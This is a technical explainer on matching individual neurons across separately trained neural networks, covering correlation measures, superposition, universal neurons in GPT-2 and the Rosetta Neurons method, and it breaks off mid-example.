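# Matching neurons across neural networks and using the matches to steer image generators

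## What it means for neurons in two networks to match

Neuron matching is the search for individual neurons, in separately trained neural networks, that respond to the same thing in the same inputs. For example, two image classifiers that start from different random weights may each develop a neuron for dog snouts, and so may a classifier and an image generator. Researchers look for such pairs partly because a neuron that recurs in many networks is less likely to be an accident of one training run. Pairs that link a classifier to an image generator can also be used to adjust a generated image until the generator's neuron behaves as the classifier's neuron did. However, "match" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

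### Neurons, generators and latent codes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function, called a nonlinearity. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron, or unit, is one coordinate of a layer's output, taken after the nonlinearity. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, one neuron (also called a "channel" or "filter") produces a grid of numbers, its activation map. High values in the map mark where the neuron responds. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), an early study of matching, compared networks whose first layer has 96 neurons, each with a map of 55 by 55 positions.

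A discriminative model takes an image and outputs a label or a description vector. A generator turns a latent code, a vector of numbers usually drawn at random, into an image. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator trains alongside a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real photographs, and training adjusts the generator's weights to make the two harder to tell apart. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps, so the starting noise serves as the latent code.

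Six models or families of models recur in this literature, and *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), a search for common neurons across vision models, used all of them:

- ResNet50 is a convolutional classifier with 50 layers. The usual version learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
- DINO is a method of training without labels, in which a network learns to give the same output for different crops of one photograph. The network may be a ResNet50 or a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence.
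- CLIP learned from images paired with text, and places an image's description vector close to that of a fitting caption.
- MAE, a masked autoencoder, learned to fill in the hidden patches of an image from the visible ones.
- StyleGAN is a GAN in which the latent code influences every layer of the generator. Some versions produce a single subject, such as cats, and one covers all of ImageNet.
- BigGAN is a GAN that takes an ImageNet class along with the latent code and produces an image of that class.

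### Correlation between two neurons

To compare two neurons, a researcher runs the same images through both networks and records what each neuron does. (If one network is a generator, it produces the images and the other network takes them in.) Each neuron then yields a long list of numbers, one per image or, for activation maps, one per position per image. The Pearson correlation of the two lists X and Y is

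r = mean[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)] / (σ_X σ_Y),

where μ is a list's mean and σ its standard deviation. It runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that the two neurons rise and fall together, and a value near 0 that neither helps to predict the other by a straight line.

Multiplying every value of X by ten makes both the numerator and σ_X ten times larger, so r doesn't change. This is what we want when matching neurons, because a neuron's scale carries no information. If we double all the weights (and the constant term) that feed a ReLU neuron and halve the weights that lead out of it, the network computes exactly what it did before.

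Correlation can miss nonlinear relations. Li and colleagues therefore repeated their matching with mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. The choice of images is a greater concern, because a neuron that responds to skis and one that responds to snow will correlate well over photographs of ski slopes but much less well once the set includes snowy fields.

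### Same inputs, same name, same work

Saying that two neurons match may mean that they fire on the same inputs, that a person would give them the same name, or that they serve the same function in their networks. Correlation measures only whether they fire on the same inputs. *Rosetta Neurons* defines matches as neurons in different models whose activations are positively correlated over many inputs, and it finds them without human labels.

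Researchers name neurons after matching them, and the names can be wrong. One of the matched neurons in that study lit up on a hat, but when the researchers generated images to activate it, they found that it responded to the colour red. Neurons with the same name may also fire differently. If a person labelled two neurons "dog" when one responds to snouts and the other to backs, their activation maps would barely overlap. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between whether a neuron recurs across systems, which can be tested without any notion of meaning, and whether it lines up with a nameable feature, which requires an outside standard for comparison.

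Recordings alone cannot show that two neurons do the same work, because that is a causal claim. If two neurons correlate perfectly but all the weights leading out of one are zero, that neuron contributes nothing to its network's output. Testing whether neurons do the same work requires an intervention, such as switching a neuron off and seeing what changes, or stitching, in which the early layers of one network feed the later layers of another. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, stitched pairs of small image classifiers with a connection that could only reorder and rescale neurons. Accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most of the layers they tested. A connection that could mix neurons did clearly better, so some of what the networks shared was not in corresponding neurons. Stitching also tests a whole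 layer at once, so a good result does not show that any particular pair of neurons matches.

### Why matching neurons is stronger than matching layers

Many comparisons of networks ignore single neurons and score whole layers instead. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), for comparing networks. Scores like CKA measure how similar one layer's responses to two images are, for every pair of images, then do the same for the other layer and compare the two tables of similarities. The score doesn't change if a layer is rotated, which means replacing its neurons with mixtures of them that preserve every distance between the layer's responses to different images. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property, partly because it means the order of the neurons doesn't affect the score.

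It also makes the score insensitive to many other differences. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) compares two ways of aligning layers of the same size as closely as possible, one using the best rotation or reflection and the other using the best reordering of neurons. Reorderings are a small subset of rotations and reflections, so if each neuron in one layer has an exact copy in the other, a score unaffected by rotations and reflections will be perfect. But a perfect score doesn't guarantee that each neuron has an exact copy, even in layers of only two neurons.

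Suppose an input has two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Network A has one neuron for each feature, a₁ = f₁ and a₂ = f₂. Network B's neurons hold the normalised sum and difference of the features, b₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and b₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2. B loses no information, since (b₁ + b₂)/√2 equals f₁ and (b₁ − b₂)/√2 equals f₂. Any later layer that computes weighted sums can therefore read either feature from either network, and the CKA score between the networks is 1, the maximum.

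Now correlate single neurons. All four have variance 1, so the correlation of a₁ with b₁ is just their covariance. The f₂ part of b₁ is independent of a₁ and drops out, which leaves 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other pairs work the same way:

| | b₁ (sum) | b₂ (difference) |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ (first feature) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| a₂ (second feature) | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Every entry has the same size, so no neuron fits one candidate partner better than the other. A rule that accepts only positive correlations would pair a₂ with b₁ and a₁ with b₂, but it would reverse the pairing if B stored f₂ − f₁ instead. With real data, sampling noise would also break the ties, and a nearest-neighbour search would return pairs with a correlation of 0.71, which looks like a good match. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives the general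 rule that a neuron for one feature correlates at 1/√n with a neuron that mixes n features equally, including that one. For three features, the correlation is 0.58.

Matching neurons is the stronger claim, but only for the neurons that are matched. If fifty pairs match between networks with thousands of neurons, we learn a good deal about those pairs but nothing about the other neurons.

### Why a network might prefer some axes to others

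If networks ended up with arrangements like A or B at random, searching for matching neurons would be nearly hopeless. Nothing prevents this in a purely linear network, where a single neuron could stand for anything. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) point out in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that if you rotate the first layer of such a network, the next layer can apply the reverse rotation and the output stays the same.

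A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately changes this. Suppose both networks in the example apply ReLU to two inputs, one with features (1, 3) and the other with features (0, 4). Network A outputs (1, 3) and (0, 4), so the inputs remain distinct. In network B, both inputs have the sum 4/√2 and a negative difference, which ReLU sets to zero. B therefore outputs (2.83, 0) for both, and no later layer can tell them apart. A loses other distinctions, those among negative values, so after ReLU the two networks no longer carry the same information. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the neurons of such a layer a privileged basis, because the architecture encourages features to line up with single neurons, although it does not force them to.

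Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their outgoing weights, doesn't change the function a network computes. Neuron 17 in one network therefore has no special relation to neuron 17 in another, and finding a correspondence takes a search. Godfrey and colleagues proved that reordering neurons and rescaling them by positive factors are the only linear changes to a ReLU layer that the next layer can undo for every possible input. Retraining the later layers does not remove this limit. When Brown and colleagues randomly rotated the layers of an image classifier, one after another, and retrained whatever came after each, accuracy fell about as far as if the rotated layers had kept random, untrained weights.

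A network cannot work in an arbitrary basis, but Brown and colleagues found that networks from different random starts arrived at different ones. Theory gives some reason to expect agreement under special conditions. ReLU puts a kink in the network's response where a neuron's input crosses zero, and no linear map can smooth it away. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) use this in *Contravariance Theory* to prove that if two networks agree up to a linear map just before a nonlinearity and again at the next layer, the neurons whose nonlinearity the task uses must match one to one, up to scale. The theorem covers at least m/d of the layer's neurons, where d is the layer's width and m is the smallest number of such neurons with which any network of that design can solve the task. If a task needs 100 of them and the layer has 2,000 neurons, the theorem guarantees matches for at least 5% of the layer. The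 guarantee is strongest for narrow layers and hard tasks, but practical networks usually have more neurons than they need.

Language models show a weaker preference for their own coordinates in the residual stream, where the theorem predicts none. The residual stream is the running vector that each block of the model reads and adds to, and it has no nonlinearity acting on single coordinates. De Varda and colleagues paired each coordinate of one model with its best-correlated coordinate in another, then tested the pairs on sentences they had held back. The average correlation was 0.27, and fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models, so it is unlikely to be chance. The best rotation they found still scored far higher than the models' own coordinates. They suspect that part of the preference comes from Adam, a common training algorithm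 that scales the update of each weight separately.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Each of network B's two neurons responds to two unrelated features, which makes it polysemantic. A neuron that responds to only one feature is monosemantic. B has as many neurons as features, and its neurons are polysemantic only because the features lie at an angle to them. In superposition, by contrast, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must be polysemantic.

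Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because two features that share a neuron then rarely interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

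Neurons can be hard to match because two networks can hold the same features but distribute them differently across their neurons. Suppose one network groups its features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and another as (2, 3), (4, 5). With equal weights and independent features, the best available pair of neurons shares one feature and correlates at 0.5. Longon and colleagues saw this when they trained small networks on 64 artificial features from different random starts. Among the features that both networks in a pair had learned, the groupings differed so much that almost no neuron correlated above 0.5 with any neuron in the other network. Agreement between the larger networks rose sharply after the researchers separated the features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary.

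A neuron may have no match because the other network lacks the feature or because it spreads the feature over several neurons, so a missing match alone doesn't show that the feature is absent. Even a strong match doesn't guarantee that the neurons can be described by a single feature, because two polysemantic neurons that mix the same features in the same proportions will correlate perfectly.

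## Networks that differ only in their random start

The most controlled test of whether neurons recur across networks is to train one architecture on the same data several times and change only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and often the order of the training examples. If neurons rarely match under these conditions, there is little reason to expect more matches between networks that also differ in design or task. Published estimates of how many neurons in a layer match range from most to almost none, partly because researchers define a match very differently.

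### One-to-one matching in image classifiers

Li and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier on ImageNet from different random starts. The classifier was a slightly modified AlexNet, with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected layers. The four networks reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84% on the validation images. The researchers then recorded each neuron's activations on those images and, for a pair of networks, correlated each neuron in one with every neuron in the same layer of the other.

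They paired the neurons in two ways. In the first, called semi-matching, each neuron in the first network takes its most correlated partner in the second, and several neurons may take the same one. In the second, bipartite matching, each neuron gets a partner of its own, and the pairing is the one with the largest total correlation. (Later studies that compare different architectures often keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's best partners, a rule called mutual nearest neighbours.)

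Suppose a₁ correlates at 0.9 with b₁ and 0.6 with b₂, while a₂ correlates at 0.8 with b₁ and 0.1 with b₂. Semi-matching pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, for a total correlation of 1.7. Bipartite matching can either pair a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, for a total of 1.0, or pair a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for a total of 1.4. It selects the second option, so a₁ isn't paired with its best match, because a₂ correlates only weakly with b₂. A layer of 96 neurons has too many possible pairings to try them all, but standard algorithms find the best one efficiently.

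Most neurons in conv1, especially the well-matched ones, had the same partner under both rules. Where the partners differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may have different numbers of neurons for the same feature. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching must pair one of the six with an almost unrelated neuron.

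The best pairs in conv1 correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3. Average correlation was highest in conv1 and lowest in conv4. The table gives the share of neurons in the first network that had no partner in the second with a correlation above 0.5, along with approximate counts worked out from the layer sizes.

| Layer | Neurons | No partner above 0.5 | Neurons with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
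| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 80 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 161 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 142 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 31 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 64 |

Li and colleagues describe the unmatched neurons as rare features that a network does not always learn. They displayed the image patches that most activated the worst-matched neurons but did not sort those neurons into types. The word "rare" fits some layers better than others. In conv4, the great majority of neurons are unmatched, and only 31 have a partner.

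Researchers have since used bipartite matching to merge networks. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually averages unrelated neurons, so researchers first reorder one network's neurons to line up with the other's. The survey *Deep Model Merging* (2024) describes methods that match neurons by their activations and others that match them by their weights. Matching by weights requires no data. *Model Merging* (2026) sets out the conjecture behind this work, that most trained solutions lie in a single connected low-loss region once their neurons are in the right order.

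A successful merge is weak evidence that individual neurons match. Brown and colleagues found that merging worked better in networks with wider layers, even though the average correlation between neurons under the best one-to-one matching hardly changed. Averaging a trained network with a random one also did less damage when the layers were wide. This suggests that wide networks merge well partly because they tolerate noise.

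### Matching groups of neurons

A neuron with no single counterpart may still correspond to a combination of neurons. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a map that predicts each neuron in one network as a weighted sum of neurons in the other. The map minimises

squared prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights).

The second term, an L1 penalty, pushes weights to zero, so a larger λ forces the map to use fewer neurons. One-to-one matching is the extreme case, in which each neuron has a single source.

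In conv1, the error was 0.170 with no penalty and 0.172 at λ = 0.001, even though most weights in the second map were zero. A somewhat stronger penalty raised the error to 0.235, with an average of 4.7 source neurons for each predicted neuron. In conv2, a map with an average of 2.5 sources was nearly as accurate as the map with no penalty (an error of 0.392 against 0.372). If good predictions had needed hundreds of neurons, that would have suggested that the networks shared only a space, not a particular way of dividing it up. Li and colleagues concluded that the first two layers contain both features held by single neurons and features spread over a few.

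The maps for conv3 to conv5 predicted poorly even without a penalty, and the researchers couldn't say why. The networks may have learned different things, or the maps may not have finished training. The second explanation has some support, because a small penalty reduced the error in conv4 from 0.478 to 0.423, and a penalty cannot lower the smallest error a map can reach on its training data. These errors therefore don't prove that the deeper layers had little in common.

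The third method, spectral clustering, looks for groups of neurons in both networks at once. It builds a graph of all the neurons, linking any two whose correlation exceeds a threshold, whether or not they belong to the same network. It then uses the graph's eigenvectors to position strongly linked neurons close together, and divides the neurons into clusters. One cluster held four neurons from the first network and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects. This fits the idea that networks use different numbers of neurons to represent the same feature. Some clusters contained neurons from only one network. But a clustering algorithm returns clusters whether or not the data contain natural groups, and Li and colleagues did not report what it would return by chance.

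### A stricter test that almost no neuron passed

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced these methods with a single definition. They treated a neuron's responses to a set of inputs as a vector, and represented a group of neurons by the span of their vectors, which is the set of all weighted sums of those vectors. The next layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can get the same information from any two groups with the same span.

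A group X in one network and a group Y in the other form an ε-approximate match if

- for every neuron x in X, the distance from x to the span of Y is at most ε times the length of x;
- for every neuron y in Y, the distance from y to the span of X is at most ε times the length of y.

With ε = 0, the spans must be identical. The union of two matches is always a match, so each pair of layers has one largest match that contains all the others. The search for it starts with both whole layers and removes any neuron that the remaining neurons in the other layer cannot reproduce within the tolerance. Each removal may cause other neurons to fail, so this step repeats until nothing changes. Simple matches are those that cannot be broken into smaller ones. Many simple matches with one neuron on each side would mean that the networks correspond neuron by neuron.

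The earlier example of networks A and B shows the distinction. A had one neuron for each of two features, and B had one neuron for their sum and one for their difference. A's two neurons have the same span as B's two, so the four form an exact match. No smaller match exists if ε is below 0.71, because matching any one neuron that closely takes both neurons from the other network.

Wang and colleagues applied this test to VGG and ResNet image classifiers, with five random starts for each experiment. In most convolutional layers, the largest match included very few neurons, and in the deeper networks it included almost none. It often included more in layers near the input and output, which the researchers attributed to the networks sharing the same images and labels. Even in those layers, few simple matches were small. The researchers found a few small matches in fully connected layers, but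 concluded that "almost no single neuron (or a small set of neurons)" had learned a similar representation.

### Do the two results conflict?

For a single pair of neurons, we can convert one criterion into the other. If their response vectors have mean zero and correlation r, the part of one vector that scaling the other cannot reproduce has relative length √(1 − r²). The pair matches only if this length is at most ε.

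| Correlation r | Part left over, √(1 − r²) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |

A pair of neurons that barely counted as a match in the first study would need a tolerance of 0.87 in the second, which would accept almost anything. A tolerance of 0.3 requires a correlation above 0.95. Most of the pairs that Li and colleagues counted could therefore fail the second study's test even if the two studies' findings about the networks are consistent.

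The translation isn't exact, because Wang and colleagues did not subtract the mean. Activations after ReLU are never negative, so the activation vectors of two unrelated neurons still point in partly the same direction, which makes the test easier to pass. If each neuron's mean equals its standard deviation, a correlation of 0.5 leaves a residual of 0.66 instead of 0.87, but the pair would still fail at a tolerance of 0.5.

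The group matches may not be close enough to count as strict subspace matches either, though they do show a relationship between small groups of neurons. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the error was about 0.5 in every layer under the strongest penalty, which should leave a map with almost no predictive power. The conv1 map with 4.7 sources per neuron had an error of 0.235, nearly half of that. If 0.5 does represent a map that predicts nothing, the part of a neuron that the conv1 map failed to predict was typically about two-thirds of the neuron's own length.

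The studies may really disagree about the first layer. Li and colleagues found some pairs there with correlations near 1, which should pass at quite small tolerances, while Wang and colleagues found few small matches near the input. The architectures differed, and neither team applied both criteria to the same networks, so these results can't show whether the disagreement is real. The studies largely agree on the middle layers, since 92% of conv4 neurons failed even the lenient test. Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks had learned completely different representations or whether subspace matching was a poor measure of similarity.

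### Untrained networks also match

A correlation between matched neurons is hard to interpret without knowing what the same search finds in networks that share no learned features. Brown and colleagues matched untrained networks with random weights and compared the results with those for trained networks. The untrained networks had a higher average correlation at every width except the narrowest. Wang and colleagues also found some similarity between two untrained networks. They suggest that when two networks have many neurons with weights drawn from the same distribution, some neurons will resemble each other without any learning.

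Training therefore seems to make most neurons in different networks less alike, at least in these classifiers. Some matches may still be more than accidents, because a lower average can hide a small set of neurons that agree closely after training. But an average correlation well above zero is not by itself evidence of convergent learning, and Li and colleagues did not compare their results with untrained networks.

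### Universal neurons in GPT-2

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) extended the question to language models and included a baseline. Its main experiment used five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random seeds. GPT-2 predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The neurons came from the model's MLP layers. Each layer reads the residual stream, applies a nonlinearity to its 4,096 neurons and writes the result back. Each copy has 24 such layers, for a total of 98,304 neurons.

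The researchers ran 100 million tokens of text through the models. Storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept running sums from which they could calculate every correlation at the end. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the most correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other four. They then repeated the search after multiplying each layer of the other copy by a matrix of random numbers, which replaces its neurons with random mixtures of them. The score for neuron i, called its excess correlation, is

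ϱᵢ = average over the four other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture).

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5. If the best random mixture correlates with a neuron at 0.2, for example, the best real neuron must average above 0.7. This is much stricter than a cutoff of 0.5 on the correlation alone, though they acknowledge that they have no principled reason for choosing a particular threshold. The baseline tests whether single neurons match better than arbitrary directions in the same layer, but not what untrained models would produce.

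In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 neurons passed, or about 1.3%, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small, so the fraction may fall as models grow. In Pythia-160M, a model from another family, 1.26% passed. These percentages are not comparable with the 83% in AlexNet's first layer, because the models, cutoffs and baselines differ.

Neurons that matched in one copy usually matched in all of them. Gurnee and colleagues found each universal neuron's best correlation in every copy, and the highest and lowest of these differed by only 0.105 on average. The best partners also tended to be at a similar depth. But the search uses the semi-matching rule, which lets many neurons share one partner, and they found many near duplicates, including 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. There are therefore more universal neurons than different features they represent.

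### What the universal neurons respond to

Universal neurons are mostly inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single feature. Most other neurons have inputs that roughly follow a bell curve. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights.

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, the researchers wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test takes a property, such as whether a token contains a digit, and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation that property explains. They describe these families:

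- Unigram neurons respond to one particular word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers. Some respond to a single letter and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Such neurons passed the cutoff for 18 of the 26 letters.
- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example when it contains a comma.
- Position neurons depend on how far into the text the token is.
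- Syntax neurons respond to features such as negation, plurals or verb forms.
- Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, such as medical text or places in Canada.

These categories miss some neurons because a test can only find properties that someone thought to include. The semantic neurons were the hardest to test for automatically.

Gurnee and colleagues also studied how neurons affect the network's predictions. They multiplied each neuron's outgoing weights by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token, to estimate which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Some neurons raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and others lower them. In all five copies, neurons that raise scores became more common through the second half of the network, but those that lower scores predominated near the end. This pattern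 in the weights, which can be found without pairing neurons, also appeared in five Pythia models.

### Interventions on single neurons

The interventions covered only a few of these neurons. One had the 15th-largest weights in a copy of GPT-2 Medium, yet almost no direct effect on the scores of individual tokens. The researchers suspected that it worked through layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model calculates the scores. If a neuron adds a large vector in a direction that doesn't affect the scores, the rescaling shrinks everything else in the stream, so the scores move closer together and the prediction becomes less certain.

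Gurnee and colleagues tested one neuron's effect on the model's predictions by fixing it at different values, and compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values made the prediction more uncertain while mostly preserving the ranking of the tokens. Raising a second neuron, which writes in nearly the opposite direction, made the prediction more certain, and a similar pair in GPT-2 Small had an even stronger effect. In later work, Wu, Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that these "entropy neurons" write to directions that the scoring matrix almost entirely discards. Because the 20 controls excluded neurons with the largest weights, the comparison does not show how unusual the effect is among neurons of similar size. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that forcing a neuron to a value doesn't prove that the model uses it this way. In some cases, raising the first neuron made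 the prediction more certain.

Another intervention involved attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can read. If all of it goes to the beginning-of-text marker, the head usually outputs very little, so it is effectively off. When the researchers removed one neuron's contribution to a particular head's input, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew, so the neuron had been helping to switch the head off. They give five more examples of neurons that switch heads on or off.

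These experiments provide good evidence about what certain neurons do within one copy of a model. However, the researchers chose the first entropy neuron for its large weights and small direct effect, and found the attention neurons from their weights. They did not test whether intervening on a neuron has the same effect as intervening on its best match in another copy. We therefore know that some neurons correlate across seeds and that some have identifiable functions, but not how often matched neurons have the same function.

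### When universal neurons appear

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed universal neurons through training. They compared five copies of GPT-2 Small on 5 million tokens at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (25%, 50% and 75% of the full run). They used the same excess correlation but scored each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four.

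| Training steps | Cutoff 0.4 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share of universal neurons grows at every cutoff, but most of the growth comes before the first measurement. At a cutoff of 0.5, the share at 100,000 steps is already 83% of the share at 300,000. Universal neurons clearly appear within the first quarter of training, though these checkpoints cannot show how early. In the table, lowering the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.4 more than quadruples the share, so the headline number depends heavily on the cutoff.

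Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, far more than chance would produce, since only about 5% of all neurons are universal at a given time. The share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the early middle layers. Some of the neurons that stopped being universal may have been just above the cutoff and then fallen below it. A neuron still counts as persistent if its match changes between checkpoints, as long as the new match is good, so the result shows that universality is stable but not necessarily that each neuron keeps responding to the same thing.

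### Switching universal neurons off

Nandan and colleagues then set the outputs of universal neurons to zero. This substantially raised both the loss, which increases as the model gives less probability to the correct next token, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole distribution over possible next tokens has moved. Zeroing the non-universal neurons instead hardly changed either measure.

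This result may not show that universal neurons are special, because the paper doesn't describe matching the two groups by number, weight size or how often the neurons fire. Weight size is a particular concern because Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have larger weights. Removing a neuron with large outgoing weights can do more damage, whether or not other networks contain a copy of it.

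Differences in layer are less of a problem, because universal neurons still had a larger effect than other neurons when the researchers switched off neurons in one layer at a time. This check matters because universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect, so a comparison across the whole network could mostly reflect which layer the neurons were in.

Nandan and colleagues report switching off all the non-universal neurons, about 94% of the total, which should have hurt the model more than switching off the few universal ones. Taken literally, their result means GPT-2 Small would perform almost as well with 94% of its MLP neurons missing. That would be much more surprising than the result the paper emphasises, and it needs independent confirmation before much can be concluded from the comparison. A fairer test would switch off equal numbers of universal and non-universal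 neurons from the same layer, with similar weights and firing rates, and repeat this for many random sets of non-universal controls.

### What changing the seed can isolate

Comparing networks that differ only in their random start shows which neurons recur but not why, because the architecture and data stay fixed. For example, if every training photograph of one class has a watermark, all the networks might develop a neuron that detects it. That neuron would look universal even though it reflects a quirk of the data. A neuron might also recur because this particular architecture makes it easy to learn. Separating these explanations requires changing the data or the architecture as well.

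Brown and colleagues tested where in a network the random start matters. They trained one network, copied its early layers into a second and froze them, then trained the rest of the second network from a new random start. Freezing just two blocks of layers significantly raised the correlation between matched neurons, both in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer. The later layers of the two convolutional networks also became easier to exchange without reordering their neurons. At least some of the disagreement between the later layers of separately trained networks therefore begins in the first few layers, where each network develops its own arrangement of features that the later layers build on.

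## Matching neurons across architectures and training tasks

*Rosetta Neurons* searched for matching neurons among eight vision models, including convolutional classifiers, vision transformers and GANs. The models differed in architecture and training task, and to a lesser extent in data. The paper named the matched neurons after the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in three scripts and allowed scholars to decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs.

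Comparing networks with different designs raises problems that comparing copies of one network doesn't. Two neurons that respond to the same thing may be in different layers, with activation maps of different sizes and values on different scales. A generator also doesn't take images as input. The procedure has to handle these differences before it can correlate the neurons' activations.

### Generating the images and correlating the maps

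The procedure compares one generator, G, with one discriminative model, D. G turns each of n random latent codes into an image, which the researchers then pass to D. For each image, they record the activation map of every neuron in both models.

The researchers take each neuron's values after the nonlinearity because they found that these values tend to give distinct activation maps. In a transformer, the nonlinearity is often GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. A transformer neuron has one value for each image patch, so arranging the values by patch gives its activation map.

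If a neuron in G has an 8 by 8 map and one in D has a 14 by 14 map, the procedure enlarges the smaller map to 14 by 14. It uses bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new value with a weighted average of the nearest old ones. Both maps then have m × m positions. Let G(j, i, x) be the value of neuron j in G at position x of image i, and define D(k, i, x) in the same way for neuron k in D. The mean and variance of neuron j cover all images and positions:

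μⱼ = (1 / nm²) × Σ G(j, i, x)

varⱼ = (1 / (nm² − 1)) × Σ (G(j, i, x) − μⱼ)²

The correlation between neurons j and k is then

r(j, k) = (1 / (nm² − 1)) × Σ (G(j, i, x) − μⱼ)(D(k, i, x) − μₖ) / √(varⱼ × varₖ).

The formula printed in the paper omits the factor 1/(nm² − 1). This doesn't change the ranking among pairs with maps of the same size, because the factor is constant for them. It would matter across sizes, because a 16 by 16 map has four times as many positions as an 8 by 8 map and would get a score four times as high for the same correlation. The omission is probably a slip in the notation, since the paper calls its measure the Pearson correlation, which includes the factor. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, a follow-up by Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), prints the corresponding factor.

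The 2023 paper also calls the correlation a distance and defines a neuron's neighbours as those at the smallest distance. Read literally, this would select the most negatively correlated neurons, but the neighbours are meant to be the most positively correlated ones. These are the nearest neurons if we rescale each neuron's values to have mean 0 and variance 1, because the average squared difference between two neurons is then 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation. This difference is 0.4 for a correlation of 0.8 and 1.2 for a correlation of 0.4.

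Using positions as well as images makes the comparison stricter. Suppose one neuron responds to car wheels and another to windscreens. Their average activations over each image correlate well, because both neurons are active when there is a car and inactive when there isn't. Their maps peak in different places, though, so their correlation over positions is much lower. However, images often share a layout. If the subject is nearly always in the middle, two neurons that are active there will correlate to some extent whatever they detect.

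This procedure cannot match two GANs directly, because neither takes images as input and a latent code that produces a particular cat in one does not produce the same cat in the other. A direct match would require making both GANs produce the same image, which the researchers describe as not straightforward. They can link neurons in two GANs only when both neurons match the same neuron in a discriminative model. This is weaker evidence than a direct match, because each GAN's matches come from its own images and nobody has measured the correlation between the two GAN neurons. The researchers also tried diffusion models, without success.

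Another concern is that D learned from photographs but the matching uses generated images. Dravid and colleagues later tested this by matching two discriminative models on real images, then on images from a diffusion model. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated set gave about 93% as many matches as the real one. The overlap between the two sets of matches (the number in both, divided by the number in either) was about 0.8. Most matches therefore do not depend on whether the images are real, at least for those models and that generator. Images from the older GANs may differ more from photographs.

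### Mutual nearest neighbours

Every neuron in G has a most correlated partner in D, even if the correlation is poor. The procedure therefore keeps a pair only if the choice is mutual:

BB(G, D; K) is the set of all pairs (j, k), with neuron j in G and neuron k in D, for which k is among the K neurons in D most correlated with j, and j is among the K neurons in G most correlated with k.

BB stands for "best buddies", another name for mutual nearest neighbours. The search covers every layer of both models, so the two neurons in a pair can be at quite different depths.

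Suppose G and D have three neurons each, with these correlations:

| | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| g₂ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| g₃ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

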